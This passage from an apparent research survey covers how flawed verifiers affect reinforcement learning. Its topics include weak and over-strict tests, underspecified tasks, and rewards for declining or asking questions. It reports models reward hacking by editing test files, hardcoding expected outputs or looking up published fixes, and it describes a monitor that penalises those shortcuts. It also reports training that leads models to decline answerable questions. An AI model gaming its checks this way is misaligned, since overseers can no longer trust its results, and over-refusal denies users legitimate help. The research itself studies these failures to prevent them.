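In later work, Rajan accepted a new test only if the reference fix passed it and the wrong patch failed it. The pipeline found such tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data. These tests can still reject other valid solutions.

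### Tasks with a machine-written verifier

When a model invents the whole task, the reference solution may also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B explore an environment such as a simulated shop and write tasks for itself, each with a checking function, an example solution and the three failure cases mentioned earlier. Automatic screening removed most of the tasks, as the table shows for three versions of the method.

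| Requirement | Tasks that passed |
|---|---|
| The checking function runs | 47.7% |
| It also accepts the example solution | 9.5% |
| It also rejects every failure case | 5.2% |

One of the researchers labelled 50 attempts at the surviving tasks from each version. Requiring a working solution removed many impossible tasks but increased false positives, because a function that accepts everything always accepts the example solution, while a sound function rejects it whenever the model has made a mistake. If 4% of the generated functions accepted everything, their tasks would all pass the screen, and since 9.5% of tasks survive, they would make up about 40% of the survivors.

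The failure cases fixed this problem. The researcher found no false positives among the 50 attempts at fully screened tasks, though a true rate of a few percent could still produce none in a sample that small. Many of the remaining failures came from incomplete instructions, such as a request to return "one of my latest orders" without saying which. The example solution passes because the model that wrote it had already chosen an order.

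Training on the screened tasks raised the model's average success rate across four environments from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method, in which the model wrote only instructions and judged its own attempts, reached 12.9%. The two methods also explore the environment differently, so better checking may not explain the whole gap. In one environment, training on 800 of the model's own tasks helped less than training on 800 that the researchers had helped to design and inspect.

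### Testing a verifier before training

Screening tests a checking function written for one task. Many verifiers, however, serve thousands of tasks, and a developer can test these separately. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, uses fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many awkward inputs. A generator produces wrong or unusual answers, and both the verifier and a stricter version check them. If only the stricter version rejects an answer, the verifier may be faulty, so the developer inspects the answer, repairs the verifier if necessary and tests it again with new answers.

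Ray first tried this on verifiers with deliberate mistakes, which accepted 83% of the wrong maths answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls (structured requests to other software) and 56% of the wrong programs. These rates are a poor guide to verifiers in use, because Ray designed the answers to expose common faults. Developers can learn more from the effect of each repair. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the maths rate from 83% to 23%, and comparing numbers more strictly removed the remaining errors.

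Ray also tested existing verifiers. The rule-based maths checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, which all mentioned the right value but didn't present it as the final answer. Whether this is a fault depends on what the task asks for. A stricter checker rejected all 60. Ray calls the choice between them a trade-off because the stricter checker accepted fewer answers overall, but both accepted all 40 correct answers, so the test showed no downside to being strict. A third verifier rejected all 80 wrong tool calls only because it couldn't read any of them, so a false-positive rate of zero doesn't always mean that a verifier can recognise wrong work.

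These experiments used a simple search rather than training a language model. The search repeatedly kept and varied the answers that scored highest with the faulty maths verifier. Its final answers had an average reward of 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 15% of them.

Fuzzing a verifier can't find faults in the rest of the environment. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* describes several such faults, drawing on Auriel W's years of reading training records, including work on Google's Gemini models. This is one practitioner's experience, not a measurement. In one example, a simulated sales system returns old data, so an agent that makes a sensible decision loses reward and learns to avoid the right procedure. In another, a customer-support agent earns a reward for marking a ticket as resolved even if the customer still has the problem. Some environments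 also fail to reset fully, so one attempt affects the reward for the next. If the environment causes more than 5% of attempts to fail, Auriel W recommends fixing it before blaming the model, but gives no data to support that threshold.

### A direct comparison of weak and strong tests

Audits don't show what a model learns from the errors they find. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested this by training pairs of models that differed only in the tests that set their rewards. Both models in a pair started as Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and trained with GRPO for 400 steps on the same 250 short Python problems from MBPP. One model was rewarded using the original tests, about three per problem. For the other, about 105 automatically generated tests per problem replaced the originals. The study repeated this with five random seeds and specified its main analysis before the training runs.

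On 292 new problems, the models trained with the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher on average than those trained with the weaker tests. The upper 95% confidence bound on this gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that the study had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. But training improved scores by only about 2 points, so the weaker tests could still have prevented about a third of the possible improvement.

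Models trained with the weak tests received 8.37 points more reward during training than models trained with the stronger tests, but performed almost the same on new problems. A developer who judged progress by training reward would have concluded that the models trained with weak tests were clearly better.

### Predicting where the reward leaks

Before training, the study sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and ran both sets of tests on them. It measured a problem's leakiness as the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the stronger ones. Problems that were leakier in this audit also tended to have a larger share of rewarded programs fail the stronger tests during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean exactly the same order). On the 77 problems the audit flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the stronger tests, compared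 with 2.1% on the other problems. About half of these failures came from 18 problems, so a developer could start by repairing those.

The study classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests and found real bugs in 47.57% of them (95% interval: 36% to 61%). Many of the others failed because of faults in the stronger tests, which sometimes rejected valid code or used inputs that the problem didn't allow. The estimate started at 68.84% and fell as the researcher identified more of these faults.

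The training experiment therefore compared two imperfect verifiers, and it may understate the value of an accurate one. The faults also inflate the correlation somewhat, because a stronger test that wrongly rejects a certain kind of program will do so both before and during training.

### Selection of existing errors or learned exploitation

If a model learned to exploit the weak tests, a growing share of its rewarded programs should fail the stronger ones, but this share didn't grow in any of the three model families. In 800-step runs on two of the families, groups in which every accepted program failed the stronger tests didn't become more common either, although the statistical test for the Llama model would probably have missed a rise of four points.

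The untrained models already made the same mistakes. For 11 recurring errors, the study compared programs from before and after training that passed only the weak tests. For 9 of those errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common before training as after. The trained models hadn't settled on particular wrong programs either. In the largest cluster of real bugs, all 55 programs were different. These results suggest that the weak tests rewarded errors the models were already making and didn't teach them to look for gaps in the tests.

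GRPO's scoring helps explain this, because it doesn't favor wrong programs that pass the tests over correct ones in the same group. But in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the stronger tests, so only wrong programs received positive advantage. This could have increased the share of errors, but no increase appeared during these runs.

The results cover models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters writing short functions. Longer tasks offer more opportunities for shortcuts, and a more capable model may be better at finding them.

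### Larger effects on longer tasks

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit from stronger tests when training a model to fix bugs in software repositories. The study started with 17,861 tasks from R2E-Gym and two other public sets. All the tasks had passed the usual check on the buggy program and the reference fix, but for 5,351 of them (30%), the tests gave full reward to a plausible wrong patch that a model had written from the issue alone.

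They then strengthened these tests. Each new check had to accept the reference fix and could require only behaviour that followed from the issue or from how the software already worked. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the resulting 4,889 tasks separately with the original and the strengthened tests. The model solved 59.1% of the SWE-bench Verified problems after 200 steps with the strengthened tests, but never more than 55.5% in 350 steps with the original ones.

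The original tests also affected which tasks the model practised. The trainer permanently removed a task once the verifier accepted all eight attempts in a group. By step 250, it had removed 40.9% of the tasks with the original tests but only 29.0% with the stronger ones. A weak test can therefore end practice on a problem that the model hasn't learned to solve. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference in removals to false successes, although the trainer would also remove fewer tasks if the stronger tests rejected some valid patches.

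The evidence is limited because most of their comparisons used a single random seed, and they also used SWE-bench Verified to choose the best version of the model during training.

### Catching shortcuts that tests can't detect

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) found that models sometimes passed software tasks by looking up the published fix. Stronger tests can't catch this when the copied patch is correct, even though the model hasn't practised solving the problem. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts.

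The team added a monitor that reads the full record of each attempt and reduces the reward for forbidden shortcuts. The table shows the monitor's average effect across three versions of SWE-bench.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total that passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

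The total pass rate fell by 7.7 points, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor. But the monitor also helped determine which successes counted as clean, so any shortcut it missed would be counted as clean too. The team reduced this risk by regularly reviewing new attempts and updating the monitor.

In another experiment, the team removed tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests before reinforcement learning. Scores rose on two SWE-bench versions and stayed about the same on the third. Low-quality tasks were especially common among those the model never solved, so keeping them would have wasted many attempts.

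### When more data beats a better filter

*The Verification Horizon* also tested whether a better filter helps fine-tuning. A strong model wrote complete software projects, and an evaluator model inspected and tested them. The team then fine-tuned Qwen 3.6 Turbo on three selections of the projects. The table gives each run's final score on a benchmark where the model scored 11.41 before training.

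| Selection | Examples | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Projects that the evaluator approved | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| All projects | 19,050 | 24.75 |

The evaluator's selection beat a random sample of the same size by 1.91 points. That gap is hard to interpret because the score of the model trained on all the projects fluctuated in the second half of its run, from 23.14 to 21.15 and then to 24.75. Using twice as much unfiltered data gave the highest score but required more training.

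Zhou and colleagues found a similar benefit from keeping rejected work. They fine-tuned their small Llama model on attempts by a 70-billion-parameter model. The small model averaged 32.2% when trained on every attempt and 27.8% when trained on only the successful ones. They suggest that the failed attempts contained useful reasoning about mistakes, but keeping them also made the dataset larger.

### Why the training results differ

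The two direct comparisons of weak and strong tests gave different results, but differences in their designs could explain much of the gap.

| | *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Short Python functions | Bugs in software repositories |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion (main experiment) | 4 billion |
| Tasks flagged for weak tests | 77 of 250 | All 4,889 |
| Improvement with stronger tests | About 2 points | About 12 points |
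| Advantage over the original tests | 0.20 points (upper bound 0.75) | At least 3.6 points |

The results are closer when the losses are measured as shares of the total improvement. The repository model improved about 30% less with weak tests than with stronger ones. For the Python models, the best estimate of the reduction is about 10%, but the upper bound is about a third. Weak tests can only remove part of the improvement a model would otherwise make, and the Python models had little to gain.

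The repository experiment also had weak tests on every task, whereas more than two-thirds of the problems in the Python experiment had no detected leak. Most of the Python training signal was therefore the same for both models. The Python trainer also kept all its problems in use, so a false success couldn't remove a problem from training.

The kind of error may matter as well. A bug in one short function rarely helps a model pass the tests for another, so rewarding it has little effect elsewhere. But looking up published fixes works on many tasks, so each reward for it makes the model more likely to do it again on other tasks. In the Qwen Team's run without a monitor, a growing share of the successful attempts relied on such shortcuts. This fits Moya and colleagues' theory, in which the growth of accepted errors depends on how the model's parameters link one response to another. None of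 these experiments varied the kind of error while holding the model and tasks fixed, so its separate effect is unknown.

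## Underspecified tasks: when the verifier demands what the task never said

Tests can be too strict as well as too weak. When tests require a detail that the task statement leaves out, what the model learns depends on how often it supplies the detail anyway.

### How an omission becomes a reward

If no attempt in a group includes the missing detail, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. If a few attempts include it by luck, they get a positive advantage while equally good attempts without it get a negative one, so training favours guessing the detail.

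*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task based on an issue in pandas, a Python library for data analysis. The task is to make the function `read_json` warn users who pass it raw JSON text that they will have to wrap the text in a `StringIO` object in future. The issue doesn't specify the wording of the warning, but the hidden test accepts only the wording that the pandas developers chose.

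In one GRPO group, all eight patches added a warning. Two used the developers' wording and passed, while four others failed only the test that checks the wording. The study's version of GRPO subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the two passing patches had an advantage of +0.75 and the other six had −0.25. Across six groups for this task, 8 patches passed and 15 failed only that test. Removing the wording check let 11 of those 15 pass.

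A hidden requirement can also reward a model for doing more than the task specifies. In one task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, the issue is a request for one function to return long results in pages. The tests require the same change to a second function, which the issue doesn't mention. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 failed only the test of the second function. Only one attempt changed that function, and it was the only one that passed.

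These false negatives have no single workaround, unlike the rejected answer format in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. A particular warning text satisfies the verifier on only one task, so the model has to find each hidden detail separately unless it learns a broader habit, such as recalling published code.

### Auditing a training set by running alternative fixes

The pandas and moto tasks come from SWE-Gym, a public set of 2,438 tasks based on past changes to open-source projects. Its builders had made only the usual check with the buggy program and the reference fix, which can't reveal tests that reject other correct fixes, so Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates and unusable tasks and audited the rest with two families of models, Claude and GPT:

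1. A model from each family rates every assertion (a single check within a test) that a fix has to satisfy. It flags an assertion that could reject a correct patch because neither the statement nor the repository gives the necessary information. A naming convention visible in the repository doesn't count as missing.
2. For each flagged assertion, a coding agent from each family writes a witness, a patch that follows the statement but differs from the reference fix in the flagged detail.
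3. The agent runs the tests on the witness. The task counts as faulty if the flagged assertion rejects a witness that the family considers a reasonable reading of the statement.

If the families disagreed or were unsure, each reviewed the other's witness and they debated the case. This stage cleared 171 of the 374 tasks that reached it.

Running a witness proves that the tests reject a particular patch, but not that they should accept it. In one disputed task, the issue describes a function that mishandles zero-dimensional arrays, and the test also calls the function with a plain integer. One family objected that the issue mentions only arrays. The other replied that the issue identifies the underlying cause and demonstrates it on an integer, so a complete fix should handle both arrays and integers.

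Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejects correct fixes. About half of these verdicts involved behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth of the verdicts. A verdict could have several causes.

### Why unsolved tasks are often faulty

Faults were much more common among tasks that a model never solved. Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by having Qwen3.5-9B, the model they later trained, attempt each task eight times. They then sampled 512 tasks, excluding any that the model always solved. Of the 77 tasks it never solved, 57 (74%) had a faulty test, compared with 85 of the 435 it sometimes solved (20%). The shares rise to 83% and 28% when they include faults that the researchers could repair by adding to the task statement.

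The models that flagged the assertions had no data on how often Qwen solved each task, so they couldn't have used failure as a sign of a faulty test. Two of the researchers checked a sample without knowing the verdicts. Both found the required detail missing for 33 of 45 flagged assertions. This included all 8 from tasks Qwen never solved, but only 25 of the other 37. Among 30 assertions from tasks that had passed the audit, one researcher found 3 with a missing detail and the other found 1.

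If only 25 in 37 of the fault verdicts on sometimes-solved tasks are right, the share of those tasks that are faulty falls from 20% to about 13%. Counting only verdicts that both model families confirmed also gives 13%, while the share for never-solved tasks is still 68%. Human labels from an earlier project, PAIChecker, show a similar gap in the larger pool from which the sample came, with 61% of never-solved tasks faulty against 21% of sometimes-solved tasks.

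A developer who assumes that a task with a pass rate of zero is hard will therefore often be wrong. More attempts can help separate hard tasks from faulty ones. Qwen had 16 further attempts, with a larger budget, at the tasks in the pool that had never been solved. Of the tasks it still didn't solve, 79% were faulty, compared with 34% of those it solved at least once.

### Repairing the statement

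Zhang and colleagues repaired tasks by adding the missing requirement to the statement, and they left the tests unchanged in all but one case. Two models checked that the addition didn't reveal the solution, and the repaired task then had to pass the whole audit again. Of 588 repair attempts, 184 succeeded. Many other tasks could not be repaired, often because a test relied on a private function that there was no good reason to mention in the statement.

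On the 154 repaired tasks measured before and after the repair, Qwen succeeded in an average of 2.1 more attempts out of eight. On 92 unchanged tasks that were remeasured, the average stayed the same. One moto task had left out the text of an error message, and adding it raised Qwen's successes from zero to seven.

Some of this improvement may come from hints. Another task also went from zero to seven, but its repair had to name the function the test calls, which told the model where to make the fix.

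### Why dropping unsolved tasks leaves most of the bad signal

Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves. In this sample, that would remove 57 of the 142 faulty tasks (40%), but those 57 had almost no effect on training. Zhang and colleagues traced the faulty tasks through three GRPO runs containing 3,840 groups. The model can learn about a task only from groups with unequal rewards.

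| | Never solved before training | Sometimes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks | 57 | 85 |
| Groups on these tasks (approximate) | 430 | 640 |
| Groups with unequal rewards | 21 | 461 |

The never-solved tasks account for only 21 of the 482 faulty-task groups with unequal rewards (4%). In the other groups on those tasks, nearly all attempts failed together. The 85 sometimes-solved tasks stay in the training set and supply 19.5% of all groups with unequal rewards, or 12.2% if we count only verdicts confirmed by both families. A filter that removes groups with equal rewards, as DAPO does, has the same weakness, because it also keeps tasks where some attempts happen to pass.

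Some patches on faulty tasks fail for good reasons, so not every group on such a task teaches the wrong lesson. To measure this, the researchers switched off the flagged assertions and reran the rejected patches on 20 sometimes-solved tasks where this was possible, and 30% of the patches then passed. Of the 49 groups with unequal rewards, 26 contained at least one patch that passed on the rerun.

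### Training on audited tasks

To measure the effect on learning, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The first set was the original sample. The second replaced that sample's 77 never-solved tasks with sometimes-solved ones, which imitates a pass-rate filter. The third contained audited tasks with the same mix of difficulty as the original sample. The fourth contained the audited tasks with new tests added to catch false positives. The table shows the share of attempts that solved new tasks from two benchmarks.

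| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | +1.4 |
| Original, pass-rate filter | 61.3% | 51.4% | +0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | +3.9 |
| Audited, with added tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | +4.5 |

Training on the audited tasks beat training on the original ones by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Averaged over the two benchmarks, every audited run gained more than every original run, although the two groups overlapped on each benchmark alone. The gap appeared late in training. On development tasks, accuracy with the original data peaked at 52.5% at step 30 and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while accuracy with the audited data ended at 53.0%.

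The filter's result is less certain because one of its three runs finished 5.7 points below the untrained model on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the filter's average gain would be 2.3 points, above the original set's 1.4. Audited data still beat filtered data whichever single run the researchers left out.

The audited set could have helped in two ways. It had fewer tests that reject correct fixes. Its never-solved tasks were also possible to solve, so they supplied 6.9% of the groups with unequal rewards, compared with 2.6% in the original set. The experiment can't separate these effects or show whether repairing a task works better than removing it, since only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had repaired statements. The number of groups with unequal rewards doesn't explain the gain, because the filtered set had the most.

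The original sample was also better than typical data. Zhang and colleagues had already excluded tasks whose statements a model rated as underspecified, and had limited never-solved tasks to 15%, versus 54% in the pool. An audit might help more on an unscreened set. However, the results come from one model, one source of tasks and runs of only 80 steps.

Adding tests against false positives made no detectable difference. A passing patch counted as wrong only if both model families judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke behaviour shared by the original code and the reference fix. By this strict rule, 26% of the distinct passing patches on the audited tasks were wrong, and another 37% remained undecided. The researchers turned the scripts into 493 tests covering 143 of the 512 tasks.

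These tests lowered the training reward on the 143 tasks by about 13 points. But when the researchers applied the new tests to patches from runs that hadn't used them, the reward fell by about as much, so the model had hardly adapted. Benchmark scores changed by −0.1 and +1.1 points, well within the variation between runs. The new tests caught only about a quarter of the false positives. Liu and colleagues did find a clear gain, but they strengthened the tests on every task. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so we can't tell from the scores whether the model wrote fewer wrong patches.

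This kind of audit cost at least $1.30 per task. A cheaper one may be possible, because a single rating without a witness agreed with the final verdict on 91% of tasks for Claude and 95% for GPT. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether training on tasks selected this way gives the same benefit.

### What human screening missed

Both benchmarks in that comparison have had the same fault, despite careful human review. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems in 2024, and 500 of them became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults.

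In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported the function `get_annotation`, which the problem description didn't mention, so a working solution with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that wasn't in the description. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests came from an update that fixed three.

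The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed. Even if all the others were sound, about 16% of the full benchmark would be faulty.

OpenAI also found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A test with a hidden requirement can therefore reward memorization of the published project. The models that reproduced the pandas warning may have memorized it too.

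People had written requirements for SWE-bench Pro to make its issues clearer. Nevertheless, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of those broken, while engineers reviewing them separately judged 249 broken. Some were broken because their tests accept incomplete work. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so any faults the filter missed would add to the total. OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues used a later version, after the extensive repairs that Rajan also studied.

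### When a vague task can be useful

In a task with hidden tests and nobody to ask, a response that only asks a question gets no reward. A guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward, so training favours guessing. An underspecified task can instead teach the model to look for the missing fact if the model can get it from a source such as a file, a tool or a user, and the reward gives credit for finding it. If the fact isn't available, the verifier has to accept any reasonable reading of the task, or a response that explains what is missing.

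Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how much a chance to ask helps. Their pipeline takes a complete task and removes one or two pieces of information of four types:

- the goal, such as who a summary is for
- a constraint, such as what makes a customer a "top" customer
- an input, such as which dataset to use
- context, such as which team should get a report

The pipeline can delete the information or replace it with a vague phrase. It then runs agents on the altered task several times to see whether the omission matters. If every attempt fails, the missing information is critical. If some succeed and others end differently, the effect is variable. If all succeed in the same way, the agents can infer what is missing. The pipeline discards versions that have become valid new tasks. For example, deleting the age limit from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves a request that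 makes sense but has a different answer.

The final collection has 285 versions of tasks from three benchmarks. Pu and colleagues ran each version with and without a tool for asking questions of a simulated user who knows the missing information. The table shows results for four models from late 2025 on 100 versions of SWE-bench Pro tasks. A model succeeds on a version if at least one of its three attempts passes.

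| Model | Attempts with a question | Success without the tool | Success with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 69% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

Only the model that often asked for clarification gained much. The type of missing information also mattered. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded without asking on 37% of tasks that were missing a constraint, and asking raised that rate by 41 points. On tasks that were missing context, it succeeded on 92% without asking, and asking added nothing. Vague phrases could be harder for agents than deleted details, because they often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions.

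Each question also interrupts someone. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which it used the tool. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions instead of 186, and its gain in partial progress on the MCP-Atlas tasks fell from 23.3 to 16.7 points. A reward that credits every question would not account for this trade-off.

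### Training a model to ask for missing details

In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on deliberately vague tasks with a system called SynthAgent. A large model invents a task, a workflow for solving it and a set of imaginary tools, which another model simulates. The large model then rewrites the request to leave out key details. In one example, the model being trained is told only that a shop's checkout service is returning errors again. A simulated user has the missing details, that a new version has just gone live and that the service ran out of memory, but reveals them only if asked.

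The reward depends on the steps completed and the questions asked:

$$R = I \times \frac{S + Q}{2}$$

Here $S$ is the share of the required steps that the model completes, and $Q$ is the share of the required exchanges with the user. $I$ is 0 if the model does something forbidden and 1 otherwise. A model that completes three of four steps and asks one of two required questions gets a reward of $(0.75 + 0.5)/2$, or 0.625. Different ways of doing the task can earn the same reward, but unnecessary questions don't lower the reward unless the task forbids them.

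The study trained Qwen3-8B on the same kind of tool-use data, but with complete instructions, to test how much the missing details matter. The middle column is the average over three customer-service domains in the TAU-2 benchmark, and the last column is for BFCL, which tests tool use over several turns.

| Training data | Customer service | Multi-turn tool use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 28.1 |
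| Maths and search only | 28.8 | 37.9 |
| Maths and search, plus tool-use tasks with complete instructions | 28.7 | 39.1 |
| Maths and search, plus vague tool-use tasks | 43.3 | 42.6 |

When the instructions were complete, adding the tool-use tasks to the maths and search data brought almost no improvement. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety between attempts, since a detailed request already lists the right steps and leaves the model little to discover. But the version with complete instructions also removed the conversations with the user. The gain from underspecified tasks may therefore come partly from practice at talking to users, which the customer-service benchmark requires, and not just from learning to notice what is missing.

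Another result supports this doubt. On the BFCL tasks in which the user leaves out a parameter, the 14-billion-parameter model improved by only 4.5 points after training, compared with 12 to 19.5 points on the other three groups of tasks.

### Guessing or declining when no answer exists

If nobody can supply the missing fact, a good response must say that the question has no definite answer. Ordinary RLVR gives no credit for this. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition maths, rewarding only correct answers. All four became less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of one set of these questions before training and 8% afterwards.

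The researchers then replaced 10% of the training questions with unanswerable versions, and rewarded the response "I don't know" on those. A short calculation shows what this reward teaches. Suppose a model thinks a question is unanswerable with probability $u$, and would answer it correctly with probability $a$ if it does have an answer. Declining earns an average reward of $u$, and answering earns $(1-u)a$. Declining therefore pays if

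$$\frac{u}{1-u} > a$$

When every training question has an answer, $u$ is 0 and declining never earns a reward. When some questions have no answer, a model that would get 90% of the answerable ones right should decline only if $u$ is above 47%. If it would get only 5% right, a $u$ of 5% is enough. The same reward can therefore teach a model to decline hard questions that have answers.

After training on the mixture, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 81% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 1% after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell by 2 points on school-level problems and 8 points on AMC competition questions, though the AMC set has only 40 questions. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, hardly learned to decline until unanswerable questions made up 30% of its data.

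The behaviour also spread to factual questions, and Qwen2.5-7B declined 94% of the unanswerable ones. Shi and colleagues interpret this as reasoning about uncertainty, but they tested answerable questions only in maths. A model that declined most factual questions, answerable or not, would get the same score. A manual check also found that only 87% of the modifications used to make the synthetic questions were correct, so some training data rewarded declining a question that still had an answer.

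*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reduces the incentive to decline hard questions by giving a reward of −1 for declining a well-defined question and 0 for answering it incorrectly.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026) found that models often identify the information missing from an unanswerable question but keep reasoning. Their reasoning identified it within about the first quarter of the text, so the rest may have been redundant. Three rewards that gave credit for declining to answer each made the models better at declining. A reward that also discouraged reasoning after the missing information was identified shortened the reasoning by 44% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3 points.

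### Rewarding a useful question

"I don't know" is a safe response, but it doesn't help a user fix the request. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang et al., 2026) therefore used a graded reward for questions with a missing premise. Asking for the premise gets 1.0, giving a formula with the unknown left as a variable gets 0.6, and declining to answer gets 0.3. Answering from a stated assumption gets −0.3, and inventing the premise without saying so gets −1.0. The paper trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and with two simpler ones. The middle column shows scores for responses to questions with missing premises, using the same categories as the graded reward.

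| Training | Missing-premise score | School-level maths |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8 | 83.7% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 8.7 | 93.9% |
| Reward for correct answers or "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0% |
| Graded reward | 51.7 | 91.5% |

Most of the improvement came from giving any credit for declining. The graded reward added only 3 points to the missing-premise score, which measures the behavior that reward trained. The model began declining early in training, and later asked clarifying questions and gave conditional answers more often.

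After training on correct answers alone, the model's broader score on a set of unanswerable word problems fell from 34 to 9, but a separate score for plain refusals barely changed, going from 73 to 74. The broader score may therefore have fallen because the model asked fewer questions and gave fewer conditional answers. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, found a sharp drop in refusals, though with different models and prompts.

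A reward for asking questions must also depend on what the model asks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to ask questions about software issues from which information had been removed. The model often asked for details that the issue already contained, or asked questions that would fit any issue. The study then used GRPO with a reward based on the qualities of a useful question. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) similarly rewards a model for declining to answer and for correctly identifying the missing information.

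In Tong and colleagues' experiment, nobody replies to the model's question, so the model can earn the full reward without learning to use an answer. In SynthAgent, a simulated user replies with details the model needs to finish the task.

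## Whether exploiting flawed verifiers changes a model's wider behaviour

A model that learns to exploit one verifier may behave differently on other tasks. In several experiments, models that learned exploits on one kind of task went on to cheat on another, and in some they behaved harmfully in ways unrelated to the original reward. Most of the evidence for this wider harm comes from models that exploited their verifiers often and openly.

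### How rare exploits in fine-tuning data can grow

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) followed exploits from a fine-tuning dataset into reinforcement learning. They presented the Countdown number puzzle as two Python files, one for the solution and one for the test. A model can solve the puzzle, or it can edit the files so that the test passes anyway. The training reward mostly depends on whether the test passes, with a small part for formatting. A separate check, not used in training, measures whether the model solved the original puzzle, so the researchers could count exploits exactly.

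They collected about 16,000 attempts from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes cheated by exploiting the test. The filter used the same test, so it kept these attempts, which made up about 1.2% of the data, or roughly 190 examples.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with GRPO and no fine-tuning. Two learned to exploit the test, and the other six got better at the puzzle. They then fine-tuned those six on the o4-mini data and repeated the reinforcement learning. All six began with almost no exploits. Exploits then peaked at 80% to 90% of responses in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, but stayed below 20% in two smaller models and were rare throughout in Llama-3.1-8B.

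To check the cause, the researchers removed the exploits from the fine-tuning data and trained Qwen2.5-7B again. The retrained model almost never cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy they tried. Reinforcement learning probably amplified the exploits because they earn a reward even on puzzles the model can't solve. If every honest attempt in a group fails, only the exploits get a positive advantage.

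The share of exploits in the data seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the two smaller models, cheated in less than 20% of responses after training on the large dataset, which contained roughly 190 exploits. But when 100 exploits made up 5% of a dataset of 2,000, it ended up cheating in about 80% of responses. Raising the share to 10% or 20% only made the cheating start sooner. In two small Qwen models, a larger share also raised the final rate of cheating.

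### From one coding task to another

Khalifa and colleagues then tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, showing them up to three tests per problem and hiding the rest. GPT-5-nano judged whether each program that passed the visible tests was an exploit, such as by containing the expected outputs.

| Model | Exploits before training | Exploits after fine-tuning and RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
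| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | Not given separately | 17% |

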